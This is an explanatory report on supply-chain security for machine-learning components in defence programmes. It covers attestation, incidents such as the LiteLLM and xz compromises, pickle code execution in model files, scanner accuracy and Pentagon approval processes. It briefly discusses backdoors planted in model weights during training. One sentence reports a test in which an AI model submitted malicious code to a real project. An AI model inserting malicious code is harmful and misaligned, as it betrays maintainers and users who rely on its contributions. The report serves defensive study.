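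For ordinary software, independent rebuilding is a stronger check than a signature. If a program has a reproducible build, anyone with the same source and tools can compile it into a bit-for-bit identical file. Customers can then compare hashes instead of simply trusting the publisher's machines, and a mismatch shows that the builds differed in some way.

Retraining a model rarely reproduces the same file. One reason is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences grow over millions of steps. Changes in drivers or software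 libraries add more variation.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the base model's training cluster and plants a backdoor. The publisher, unaware of this, signs the weights and issues a valid attestation. An auditor repeats the training on clean machines and gets a different hash, but the hash would have differed without the attack too, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus write that SLSA and in-toto "relocate" the problem, because the customer now has to trust whoever signed the training record.

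They call this the verifiability gap, and describe three more. One is in versioning, the ability to pin a system to a set of parts that work together and return to it later. Package managers do this for libraries, but nothing comparable enforces the links between a model and the rest of the system. If the subcontractor installs new weights and keeps the old threshold for reporting a vehicle, no installer will detect the mismatch. The problem is worst with models that a provider runs on its own servers. On one benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users had no earlier version to return to. A defence programme with its own copy of an open-weight model can close much of this gap by storing the whole tested combination, with hashes.

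Observability means being able to notice a change in behaviour and find its cause. A model that has got worse keeps giving plausible answers, without the error message that an ordinary program often produces when it fails. After a bad quantization, the drone detector might miss small vehicles while its logs show normal speed and no errors. Cesarano and Monperrus want systems to label every output with the versions that produced it and to monitor outputs for statistical shifts.

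The traceability gap concerns a model's ancestors and descendants. A model may have several parents, because developers can merge models or train one to imitate another. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA represent only predictable steps with a single parent. This slightly overstates the problem, since an in-toto record can list many input files, but neither framework has an agreed way to describe a merge or the decision to release one candidate model rather than another. The researchers propose signed statements about a model's ancestry that reveal no trade secrets. Publishers would also need a reason to issue them, and probably pressure from customers or regulators.

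### Proposed remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to check the steps that give the same result every time. Data preparation, file conversion and quantization can often be made exactly repeatable. The prime contractor could take the fine-tuned detector, repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings, and compare hashes. This would reveal whether the model had been swapped at that stage, and the contractor would then have to trust only the training.

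Trusted hardware could cover the training itself. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter, and can sign a measurement of the program with a key rooted in the chip. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses this to record training runs. Its software hashes every input to a run, executes the code in the protected area, hashes the result and signs the record, which is kept in a log based on Sigstore's. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so a customer can trace the model back through every recorded step.

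The researchers tested Atlas on the fine-tuning of BERT, a small language model, and of a model that ranks search results. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8% in every test, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The researchers also cite a separate system that fine-tuned Llama 2 in protected hardware with an overhead of less than 10%. These results are encouraging, but the Atlas tests were preliminary, and all three researchers worked for Intel, which makes the hardware.

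Other obstacles are probably more serious than cost. Most training happens on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting those is still a problem. Atlas also does not cover physical attacks, which a dishonest contractor could attempt on a machine in its own building. A record that training used a particular dataset does not help if the dataset was bad.

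Verifiable training tries to avoid the need for special hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made training repeatable by calculating at higher precision, rounding at set points and recording the rounding decisions that could differ between processors. An auditor with a different type of graphics processor could then reproduce the weights exactly. This worked for an image model and GPT-2, both small by current standards. The auditor needs the training data and has to pay for a second training run, which is reasonable for fine-tuning a drone detector but much less so for training a large base model.

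A zero-knowledge proof would let the subcontractor prove that it followed the stated procedure without showing anyone its classified pictures. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million weights, using 16 pictures per step. The notional drone detector is about the same size. Its 40 passes through 6,400 pictures would require 16,000 such steps, and proving them at that speed would take more than five months.

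### What the checks would have caught

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch used a component of the same name but distributed it from its own server. PyTorch explained that the installer gave priority to PyPI, so Linux users who installed the nightly test version between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. When a program loaded the package, it sent out SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

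Two years later an attacker targeted Ultralytics, whose library many developers use for YOLO, the family of detectors that Zheng Yuhang described in drones over Ukraine. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found two rounds of malicious releases. In the first, the attacker tampered with a cache that the project used during builds, so the genuine build process produced the malware and attested to it. In the second, the attacker used an old access token that nobody had revoked to upload releases directly, without attestations.

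Similarly, a model's name can come to refer to a different model. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that strangers could register the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and upload new models at the old addresses. A program that loaded a model by name could then receive the stranger's version. The researchers showed this in a demonstration rather than finding it in a known attack.

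Attackers hit LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they stole an upload token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process, and put two malicious versions on PyPI. Both versions collected passwords and keys. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the server and published a timeline, so its figure is probably more accurate.

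Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the October attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. The attacker used the key to gain control of all LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub, and LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malware. The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours.

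| Case | Hash recorded earlier | Signature or attestation | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Stops it | Stops it, if PyTorch signs and the installer checks | Fails; the package was available for about five days |
| Ultralytics, first round | Stops it | Fails; the attestation was genuine | Probably stops it |
| Ultralytics, second round | Stops it | Stops it; the attestation was missing | Probably stops it |
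| Abandoned model names | Stops it | Stops it, if the original publisher signed | Fails; the false model could stay up for months |
| LiteLLM, March | Stops it | Fails; customers had no reason to expect an attestation | Stops it |
| LiteLLM, October | Stops it | Fails; the pipeline signed the malware | Stops it |

Recorded hashes are so effective because they block every change, good or bad. Fixed version numbers can help even without hashes, when malware is released under a new number. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. But everyone has to update eventually, and a developer who updated during an attack would have recorded the malware's hash as the approved one.

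Attestations work best when customers can tell that one is missing. PyPI began to support them in 2024 and had more than 20,000 by the time of the announcement. LiteLLM adopted the recommended system only after the March attack. That system gives the build process short-lived credentials and lets it attach attestations. Cesarano and Monperrus use the March attack as an example of a legitimate build system signing malware. But LiteLLM says the attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded the files directly, so their description fits the October case much better.

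SLSA level 3 might have prevented the first round of the Ultralytics attack, because it requires the build platform to stop one build from influencing another. It is less clear whether level 3 would have stopped an attacker who controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories.

### From authentic to trustworthy

It is tempting to conclude that a component is safe because its signature is valid. For ordinary software, this conclusion depends on several further premises:

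1. Only the publisher can use the publisher's key and release process.
2. The release matches the public source code.
3. The tools that built the release added nothing.
4. Reviewers would have noticed anything harmful in the source code.
5. The people in charge of the project mean well.

The October attack on LiteLLM contradicts the premise about keys. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys through Sigstore. Attackers now have no stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the release process can still use it to sign files.

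In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, challenged the assumption that build tools can be trusted. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a password of the attacker's choice whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the malicious code, so the compiler also recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself and inserts the same behaviour into the result. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source. People who read the clean source code and compile it with the compromised compiler will still get a compromised compiler.

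Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document on the security of Multics, an early operating system. The document was a 1974 evaluation in which Karger and Schell suggested that a trapdoor in a compiler could survive recompilation.

David Wheeler found a decent answer to Thompson's attack for ordinary software. A reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If neither compiler has been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the files should be identical. Machine learning has no such routine test. A compromised training library could plant a backdoor in every model it trained, and retraining with a different library would give different weights even if neither library were compromised.

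The xz case undermines the premises about matching source code, review and good intentions. xz is a compression tool found in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and became a maintainer after other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired original maintainer to accept help. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of servers. The releases were authentic because a real maintainer had made and signed them.

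Most of the malicious code was in compressed test files that reviewers could not easily read. The script that activated it was in the release but not in the public repository, so comparing the two would have revealed it. Instead, an engineer at Microsoft discovered the code after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. To prevent similar attacks, PyPI now advises projects not to accept binary files from contributors. This is good advice for a compression library, but it would exclude every machine learning model, because a model's weights are a huge binary file that nobody can read.

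Fake contributors may also become easier to create. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project. One test is weak evidence of what models do in normal use. But the xz attack took years of work on a single project, and AI models could attempt the same thing on many projects at once. Maintainers therefore have less reason to trust a change because its contributor has a helpful record or because several accounts vouch for it.

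Signatures remain useful even after the signer is no longer trusted. When the xz backdoor was discovered, Linux distributors could identify the releases Jia Tan had made and revert to an earlier version. A defence programme that discovers a model publisher is dishonest can likewise identify that publisher's signed models and revert to earlier ones, provided it kept the signatures and knows which of its systems contain models built from the signed ones.

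## Checking libraries and model files for malicious code

Some model formats can contain instructions as well as numbers, so loading even a correctly signed model can run an attacker's code. In libraries, reviewers have to look for both deliberately planted malicious code and ordinary mistakes that an attacker could exploit.

### Why opening a model can run code

PyTorch and many other Python tools save models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file means carrying them out. For an array of weights, they amount to this:

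1. Import the function that builds arrays.
2. Read the size of the array and the numbers in it.
3. Call the function on them.
4. Return the finished array.

Pickle itself puts no limit on which functions a file can import. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating system commands and give it a command in place of the model's numbers. When somebody loads the file, the command runs immediately with that person's access to the machine.

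In the drone example, the subcontractor faces the greatest risk, because it loads the publisher's base model on a machine that may also hold classified aerial pictures. Malicious code in the model file could copy the pictures or alter the fine-tuned weights. The code would probably not survive conversion to another format, so the prime contractor could scan the delivered file and find no trace of it.

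### Safetensors

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer format for model files. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file is numbers. The program that reads the file copies these numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run.

A model's weights can't be used without code that defines how to combine them. This code usually comes from a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, but the publisher of an unusual model can supply its own, which Transformers downloads and runs if the user turns on the "trust remote code" option. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz note in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that developers often leave this option permanently on. Loading a model can then run code from an unknown publisher even if the weights are safe.

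Converting a pickle file to another format is also risky, because someone has to load the original file. Hugging Face has a bot that converts models and proposes the converted versions to the models' owners. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could impersonate the bot and propose altered models.

Finally, the software that reads a model file may have flaws. Keras, another machine learning library, had security features to stop model files from running code, but a flaw announced in 2025 let a crafted file bypass them, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. Safetensors is a simple format, which leaves less room for such flaws, but the drone's inference engine probably uses a more complicated one.

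Pickle is still common, even though safetensors is available. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 21% of heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face existed only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most popular. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including one with 7.2 million downloads a month. The newer figure is lower partly because it covers only recent repositories. Owners of older models have been slow to switch. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that they had not accepted 83.5% of the conversion tool's proposals.

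A defence programme can refuse pickle files. If a base model exists only in that format, the subcontractor can convert it to safetensors on a disposable machine with no network connection and no classified data, and keep only the converted file.

### How model scanners work

A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks which functions the file would import. ModelScan compares these functions with a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling compares them with a list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, uses both kinds of list.

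These scanners judge a function mainly by its name, which causes false alarms for object detectors in particular. Files for the YOLO family often import "getattr", a function that fetches a named part of an object. Scanners treat it as dangerous because attackers can also use it. Qin and colleagues examined 8,859 Hugging Face files with scan results and found 21 labelled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were fine-tuned YOLO models, much like the notional drone detector.

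A programme can load a model file with a tool that blocks every function not on an approved list, instead of scanning the file. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, works out the list from the source code of the library that made the model. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 51 of 252 harmless ones, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested.

A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated process and records what happens. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents one called ModelShield, which loads the model, runs it on made-up input and logs its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. ModelShield compares the log with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It raises an alert if the model opens a password file and then sends the contents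 to an outside address, but not if it only opens the file.

Ali and Case ran several tools on the files from the PickleBall study:

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Approved list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | List of safe functions | 2 | 252 |
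| ModelAudit | Lists and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour while running | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than they look. In 23 cases the planted code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message, and most of the others did not run properly on the test machine. A defence programme would still want to know about them, because a model has no reason to contain code from an unknown source, even if that code is harmless. Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic scanners together. ModelShield typically takes 12 seconds per model, so time is not much of an obstacle for a programme with a few models.

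DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, simulates loading a file without carrying out the risky steps. A language model then judges whether those steps are a normal part of loading. In tests, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled the test files themselves and included attacks they had discovered, so the tool may do worse on other files. They also accessed its default language model over the internet, so a classified network would need a local replacement.

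Attackers and researchers have both got malicious files past widely used scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled malicious files in one format "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported that format. A programme should therefore have its scanner list the files it could not read, and treat those files as unchecked. Even a complete scan checks only code, so it cannot find a backdoor in the model's weights.

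### Scans of public hubs

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The company flags any file that can run code, whatever the code is for, so a reported issue is not necessarily malware.

Studies that tried to confirm malicious intent found far fewer cases. Ali and Case cite an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Ali and Case's main scan covered 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 scanned there. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

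Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 as real-world malware. Many of the others were probably experiments. One of the two gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days. Its page described a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes. Comparing the two sizes would have given users good reason not to open it.

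They also ran four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 8 as malicious. The other 557 were false alarms. ModelShield found 5 of the 8.

### Why most alerts are false

The scanners in that test raised many false alarms, but even a much better one would produce mostly false alerts, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 files, of which 5 are malicious, with a scanner that detects 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

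*real alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5*

*false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

Only about 4% of the alerts are real, so staff have to examine about 23 alerts for each malicious file they find. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add half a real alert on average, and the 100 false alerts would remain. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alerts to 10. JFrog, another company that scans Hugging Face, advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives there. If that held in this example, staff would have 4 false alerts to examine.

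A scan without an alert is still useful. In the example, it lowers the chance that a file is malicious from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But those odds apply to ordinary uploads. A foreign intelligence service targeting a particular drone programme would presumably test its file against the public scanners first.

False alerts are also more manageable for a programme that imports 50 models a year than for a hub with millions. At the 1% rate, the programme would get one false alert every two years, and someone could examine it properly. But a team working with YOLO files may see the same false warning every time and learn to ignore it.

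### Reviewing library code

The quickest way to check a library is to match its SBOM entry against CVE, the main public list of known vulnerabilities. This finds only problems that have already been reported, so it would have missed the malicious LiteLLM releases in their first hours.

Static analysis can find new flaws by searching source code for risky patterns, such as a program that reads a length from a file and uses it without checking it. Fuzzing tests the running program by feeding it huge numbers of slightly damaged inputs and recording which ones crash it. For the drone's inference engine, the inputs would be damaged model files and images. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, but it can miss a planted function that secretly copies files, because that function may never cause a crash.

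A human reviewer can ask whether a piece of code belongs in the software, but there is too much code to read in full. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 1,000 working years to read the 392 million lines that Cesarano and Monperrus counted in their AI stack. Reviewers therefore have to focus on recent changes and on code that handles outside data. Central repositories such as the US Defense Department's Iron Bank can at least save each programme from repeating the automated checks.

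Project health measures help reviewers decide where to look. The OpenSSF Scorecard, for instance, automatically checks whether a project has practices such as a security policy and testing of changes. *LibVulnWatch* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader assessment in which AI agents rated 20 popular AI libraries for about 10 cents each. All 20 got the lowest score for managing dependencies, and 17 got the lowest score for security.

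Such scores are not much help in choosing a library. The scoring rules also favour libraries with no CVEs in the past two years, so a project whose maintainers look hard for flaws and publish them can score worse than one that nobody has examined. A measure of recent activity would probably have improved when Jia Tan, who later planted a backdoor in xz, joined the project.

### Vulnerabilities in machine learning libraries

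*Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, covers seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy. They searched the libraries' change histories up to September 2021 by keyword, then checked the 5,609 candidate fixes by hand and identified 683 vulnerabilities. Of these, 33% were memory management errors, 28.9% were numeric errors, and 14% involved reading or writing past the end of a block of memory.

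Numeric errors are more prominent in these libraries than in ordinary software because the libraries do a lot of arithmetic on large arrays. Suppose a library multiplies the width and height of a 50,000 × 50,000 aerial image to count its pixels. The result should be 2.5 billion, but a signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so the result wraps round to −1,794,967,296. The program may then reserve the wrong amount of memory and crash, or let an attacker overwrite other data.

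The researchers counted liberally, including many memory leaks that would only slow software down. But they list only 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow, so a programme that relied on matching CVE numbers would have missed most of the 683.

Gao and colleagues studied a harder-to-recognise type of attack, in which a small change to a library weakens the model instead of attacking the computer. In Python, any package a program loads can alter the values of other packages. Transformers alone has 305 direct and transitive dependencies, and a malicious change in one of them could switch off a defence or make a model easier to fool. The change need not open a file or use the network, so security tools have nothing suspicious to detect, and a reviewer without machine learning expertise may mistake it for a harmless change to some arithmetic.

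The drone detector might then score as well as before on ordinary pictures but be much easier to defeat with camouflage. One partial check is to run the same weights on a separately built set of libraries and compare the results on both easy and difficult pictures.

Gao and colleagues also examined security discussions in the 50 most popular machine learning projects on GitHub. They found little awareness of supply chain attacks, about the same as in other popular projects.

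### What AI changed in 2026

Language models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Anthropic has used its models to search open-source projects on a large scale, partly through Project Glasswing, which began in April and also gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model for this purpose. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals. These are the figures for 2 November:

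| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The confirmation rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritises reviewing the most serious ones first. Maintainers have patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Checking and fixing flaws has replaced finding them as the slow part of this work.

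VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. The company could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. It also counted just 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly justified and partly based on a misreading. The ledger details only some findings, but Anthropic reports 629 patches in total. If defenders found the flaws first, one would also hope to see few of them exploited.

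Maintainers' experiences differ widely. In October Anthropic began offering projects a free service that sends them reports without human review (Anthropic, *OSS Scanner*). The maintainer of radare2, a program-analysis tool, received 372 reports and found no false positives among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). The project had already been through years of static analysis and fuzzing, and pancake had fixed everything an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year. One clean AI review is therefore weak evidence that a library has no serious flaws left.

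By contrast, VulnCheck reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's 94.2%, which includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to treat as security problems.

Automatic repair is less reliable than detection. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of research that found that half of AI-generated security patches don't work. A defence programme that uses a model to fix its inference engine still needs people to test the fix.

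Attackers can use the same abilities. In August, *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026) described a race to find and patch holes, which one security professional expected to go on "forever". The race may be close. According to VulnCheck, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between early September and early November. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to other people finding the same flaws while the reports were waiting, and some of those people could be attackers.

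Military systems that get fixes late are especially exposed, because once a project publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI probably makes this faster. A drone that gets new software twice a year could fly for months with a publicly known flaw.

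## Review and approval in defence programmes

Scans and signatures provide evidence about a component, but someone still has to decide whether to use it. In the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, an authorizing official makes the final decision on security, accepting the risk of running a system and granting it an authorization to operate (ATO). Before that, contract staff, a programme office and security assessors can all review the drone detector's inherited components, though mostly through documents.

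### The drone detector's route to approval

The process starts with the contract. A standard clause requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information to meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for their own computers. Stricter rules cover machines that hold classified pictures. These rules make it harder for an outsider to steal or alter the subcontractor's files, but they do not address where the base model came from.

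The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began with self-assessments in November 2025, and its second phase was due to add third-party certification from 10 November 2026. The Department of War (2026) suspended that phase on 13 July, citing costs and barriers for smaller firms. Self-assessments remain, and SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that evaluations by government teams do too. Anchore's *DoD SWFT Initiative and Promise of cATO Fulfilled* notes that an executive who signs a false self-assessment is liable under the False Claims Act. This liability discourages lying but doesn't help firms notice their own mistakes.

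The programme office then decides which outside components are acceptable. For libraries it can use an SBOM, which the U.S. Army expects under five types of acquisition, from urgent purchases to major weapons. It has only the subcontractor's delivery papers to assess the base model.

Security assessors test the system next. A policy from the U.S. Army (2024) requires teams to build production software on certified platforms and generate an SBOM every time the build pipeline runs, and it recommends reproducible builds. The U.S. Army's *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025) directs system owners to reuse third-party assessments where possible, provided these describe the tests in enough detail. These measures suit the drone's inference engine, but the model reaches the platform as a finished file, so the platform has no record of its training.

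The authorizing official works from the assessors' paperwork. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary*, a digest of industry's views on faster approval, names four core documents: a security plan, an assessment report, a risk assessment, and a list of unresolved problems with plans for fixing them. These are part of the Risk Management Framework, the department's established approval process. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or reject it. The official has no particular reason to ask about the base model unless one of the documents mentions it.

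In the notional case, the evidence might look like this:

| Step | Who looks | Evidence on the libraries | Evidence on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Contracting officer, prime contractor | An SBOM, if the contract requires one | None, unless the contract requires it |
| Programme office | Programme manager, engineers | SBOM, licences, state of each project | Download page, delivery papers |
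| Security assessment | Security assessors | Scans, tests, known vulnerabilities | File hash, malware scan |
| Authorization | Authorizing official | Summary of the assessors' findings | Perhaps a line in the security plan |
| Reuse | Another authorizing official | The earlier documents, if the first service shares them | The same line |

The last step, known as reciprocity, saves time when it works, but it often doesn't, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Navy lieutenant's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium (Courtney, 2026). Courtney puts a typical ATO at three to six months or longer, and notes that approval for the Army's office network doesn't automatically extend to devices in the field. Test results are also hard to reuse across services. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers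 don't even have to read the Air Force's evidence.

Some of this repetition is justified, because a detector that works over desert may fail at sea. But the base model's history is the same wherever the detector is used, so every service could rely on one good investigation of it.

### The 2022 memo on open-source software

The basic policy for programme managers is the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), a memo from its chief information officer. It tells programmes to adopt existing government or open-source software before buying proprietary products, and to write new software only if nothing suitable exists. The programme manager is responsible for outside components. A manager who leaves the choice to a contractor, as in the drone example, should make the contractor accountable for it in the contract.

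The memo lists six matters to consider:

- **Support:** whether the project is active, and who contributes to it.
- **Source:** whether the copy comes from an established organisation or an unknown individual.
- **Dependencies:** whether the component relies on outdated or vulnerable parts.
- **Security:** whether the project looks for vulnerabilities, reports them openly and fixes them promptly.
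- **Integrity:** whether the project signs its releases.
- **Foreign influence:** whether a foreign government could interfere with the project, and who reviews contributions. A 2018 law on suppliers with obligations to foreign governments exempts open-source software, but the memo wants managers to consider the risk anyway.

A programme manager could answer most of these questions for the drone's inference engine, but they are less useful for the base model. The memo defines open-source software by its human-readable source code, which a file of weights doesn't have, so it is unclear whether the memo covers open-weight models. Its main security argument, that many people can review the code, doesn't apply to weights either. The memo also warns against creating a department-only version of an open-source project, because the department then has to maintain that version alone, and fine-tuning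 always creates such a version.

The memo still appears to be in force. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, doesn't list the memo as cancelled and repeats the preference for existing and open-source software. The instruction also includes procedures for build integrity, provenance and third-party components. It exempts research and prototype software until that software enters acquisition or operational use. The exemption reduces paperwork for experimenters, but a subcontractor may well choose and fine-tune its base model during the prototype stage, when it needs to keep the training records.

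The instruction also covers AI that writes software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and file this record with the other security evidence. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. If the subcontractor wrote the drone's video software with a coding assistant, the record would therefore have to include the assistant. The instruction doesn't clearly require the record to include the detector's own base model.

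### Iron Bank

Programmes can avoid some of the work by using components the department has already checked. Iron Bank, which the Air Force's Platform One team runs, is a repository of hardened containers. A container packages a program with its libraries and settings so it runs the same way on different machines. Hardening means removing whatever the program doesn't need and locking down the rest.

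A contributor to Iron Bank submits build instructions and a list of outside files with their hashes. The pipeline fetches the files, checks the hashes, builds the container without an internet connection, scans it for known vulnerabilities and signs it. The contributor has to fix or explain what the scanners find, and reviewers judge the explanations. The scans continue after publication because researchers keep finding new flaws in existing software.

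The subcontractor could take its training library from Iron Bank, and the prime contractor might find a suitable inference engine there, though neither would learn much about the model. A container can include a weights file, but the scanners compare software packages with lists of known flaws, and those lists contain almost nothing about weights. An approved container could therefore hold a model that nobody has examined.

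Much military software never passes through Platform One, so Anchore, which sells scanning software, probably overstates the requirement when it describes Iron Bank as mandatory for vendors of containerised software. The September instruction also sets up an "Enterprise Digital Arsenal", a department-wide portfolio of reusable software with its own security baseline, and Iron Bank would fit naturally into it.

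### Software Fast Track and the new risk construct

Software Fast Track is meant to shorten the approval process. Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, ordered it in April 2025, and it began on 1 June, according to AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry*. Under the plan DevX describes, an outside assessor rates the vendor on 12 risk factors, from its cyber security to its finances. The vendor submits its own SBOM and one from the assessor, and the department uses AI to look for differences between them.

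Comparing two SBOMs is a sensible way to catch a careless or dishonest vendor. But honestly prepared SBOMs can differ too, so the department should expect many harmless mismatches. A match is also weak evidence about models, because both SBOMs may leave out the base model.

The department asked industry what it could provide, and summarised 420 responses. The results were encouraging for ordinary software. Ninety percent of companies said they would provide an SBOM, although only 68% of those (about 61% of all respondents) were clearly referring to their own products. Ninety-six percent would share their risk assessments. Only 21% offered attestations, and many complained that nobody had defined a valid attestation or said whether a company could sign its own.

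Respondents also admitted that their suppliers often passed on incomplete information, and that attempts to recover the missing details by analysing the finished software could be inaccurate. The drone's prime contractor is in the same position with its subcontractor. A few companies, including some that make AI, objected that the secure development standard didn't suit their products, but the department noted that they gave little detail to support this.

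GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that Fast Track is turning from a 90-day sprint into a permanent system. The department's summary states that it is not an implementation plan. The number of products approved this way is unconfirmed.

In September 2025 the department announced a broader reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, to replace periodic, document-heavy reviews with automated checks and continuous monitoring. It has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Under a continuous ATO, the official approves the team's process for making and monitoring software, and the team can then release updates without a new approval each time.

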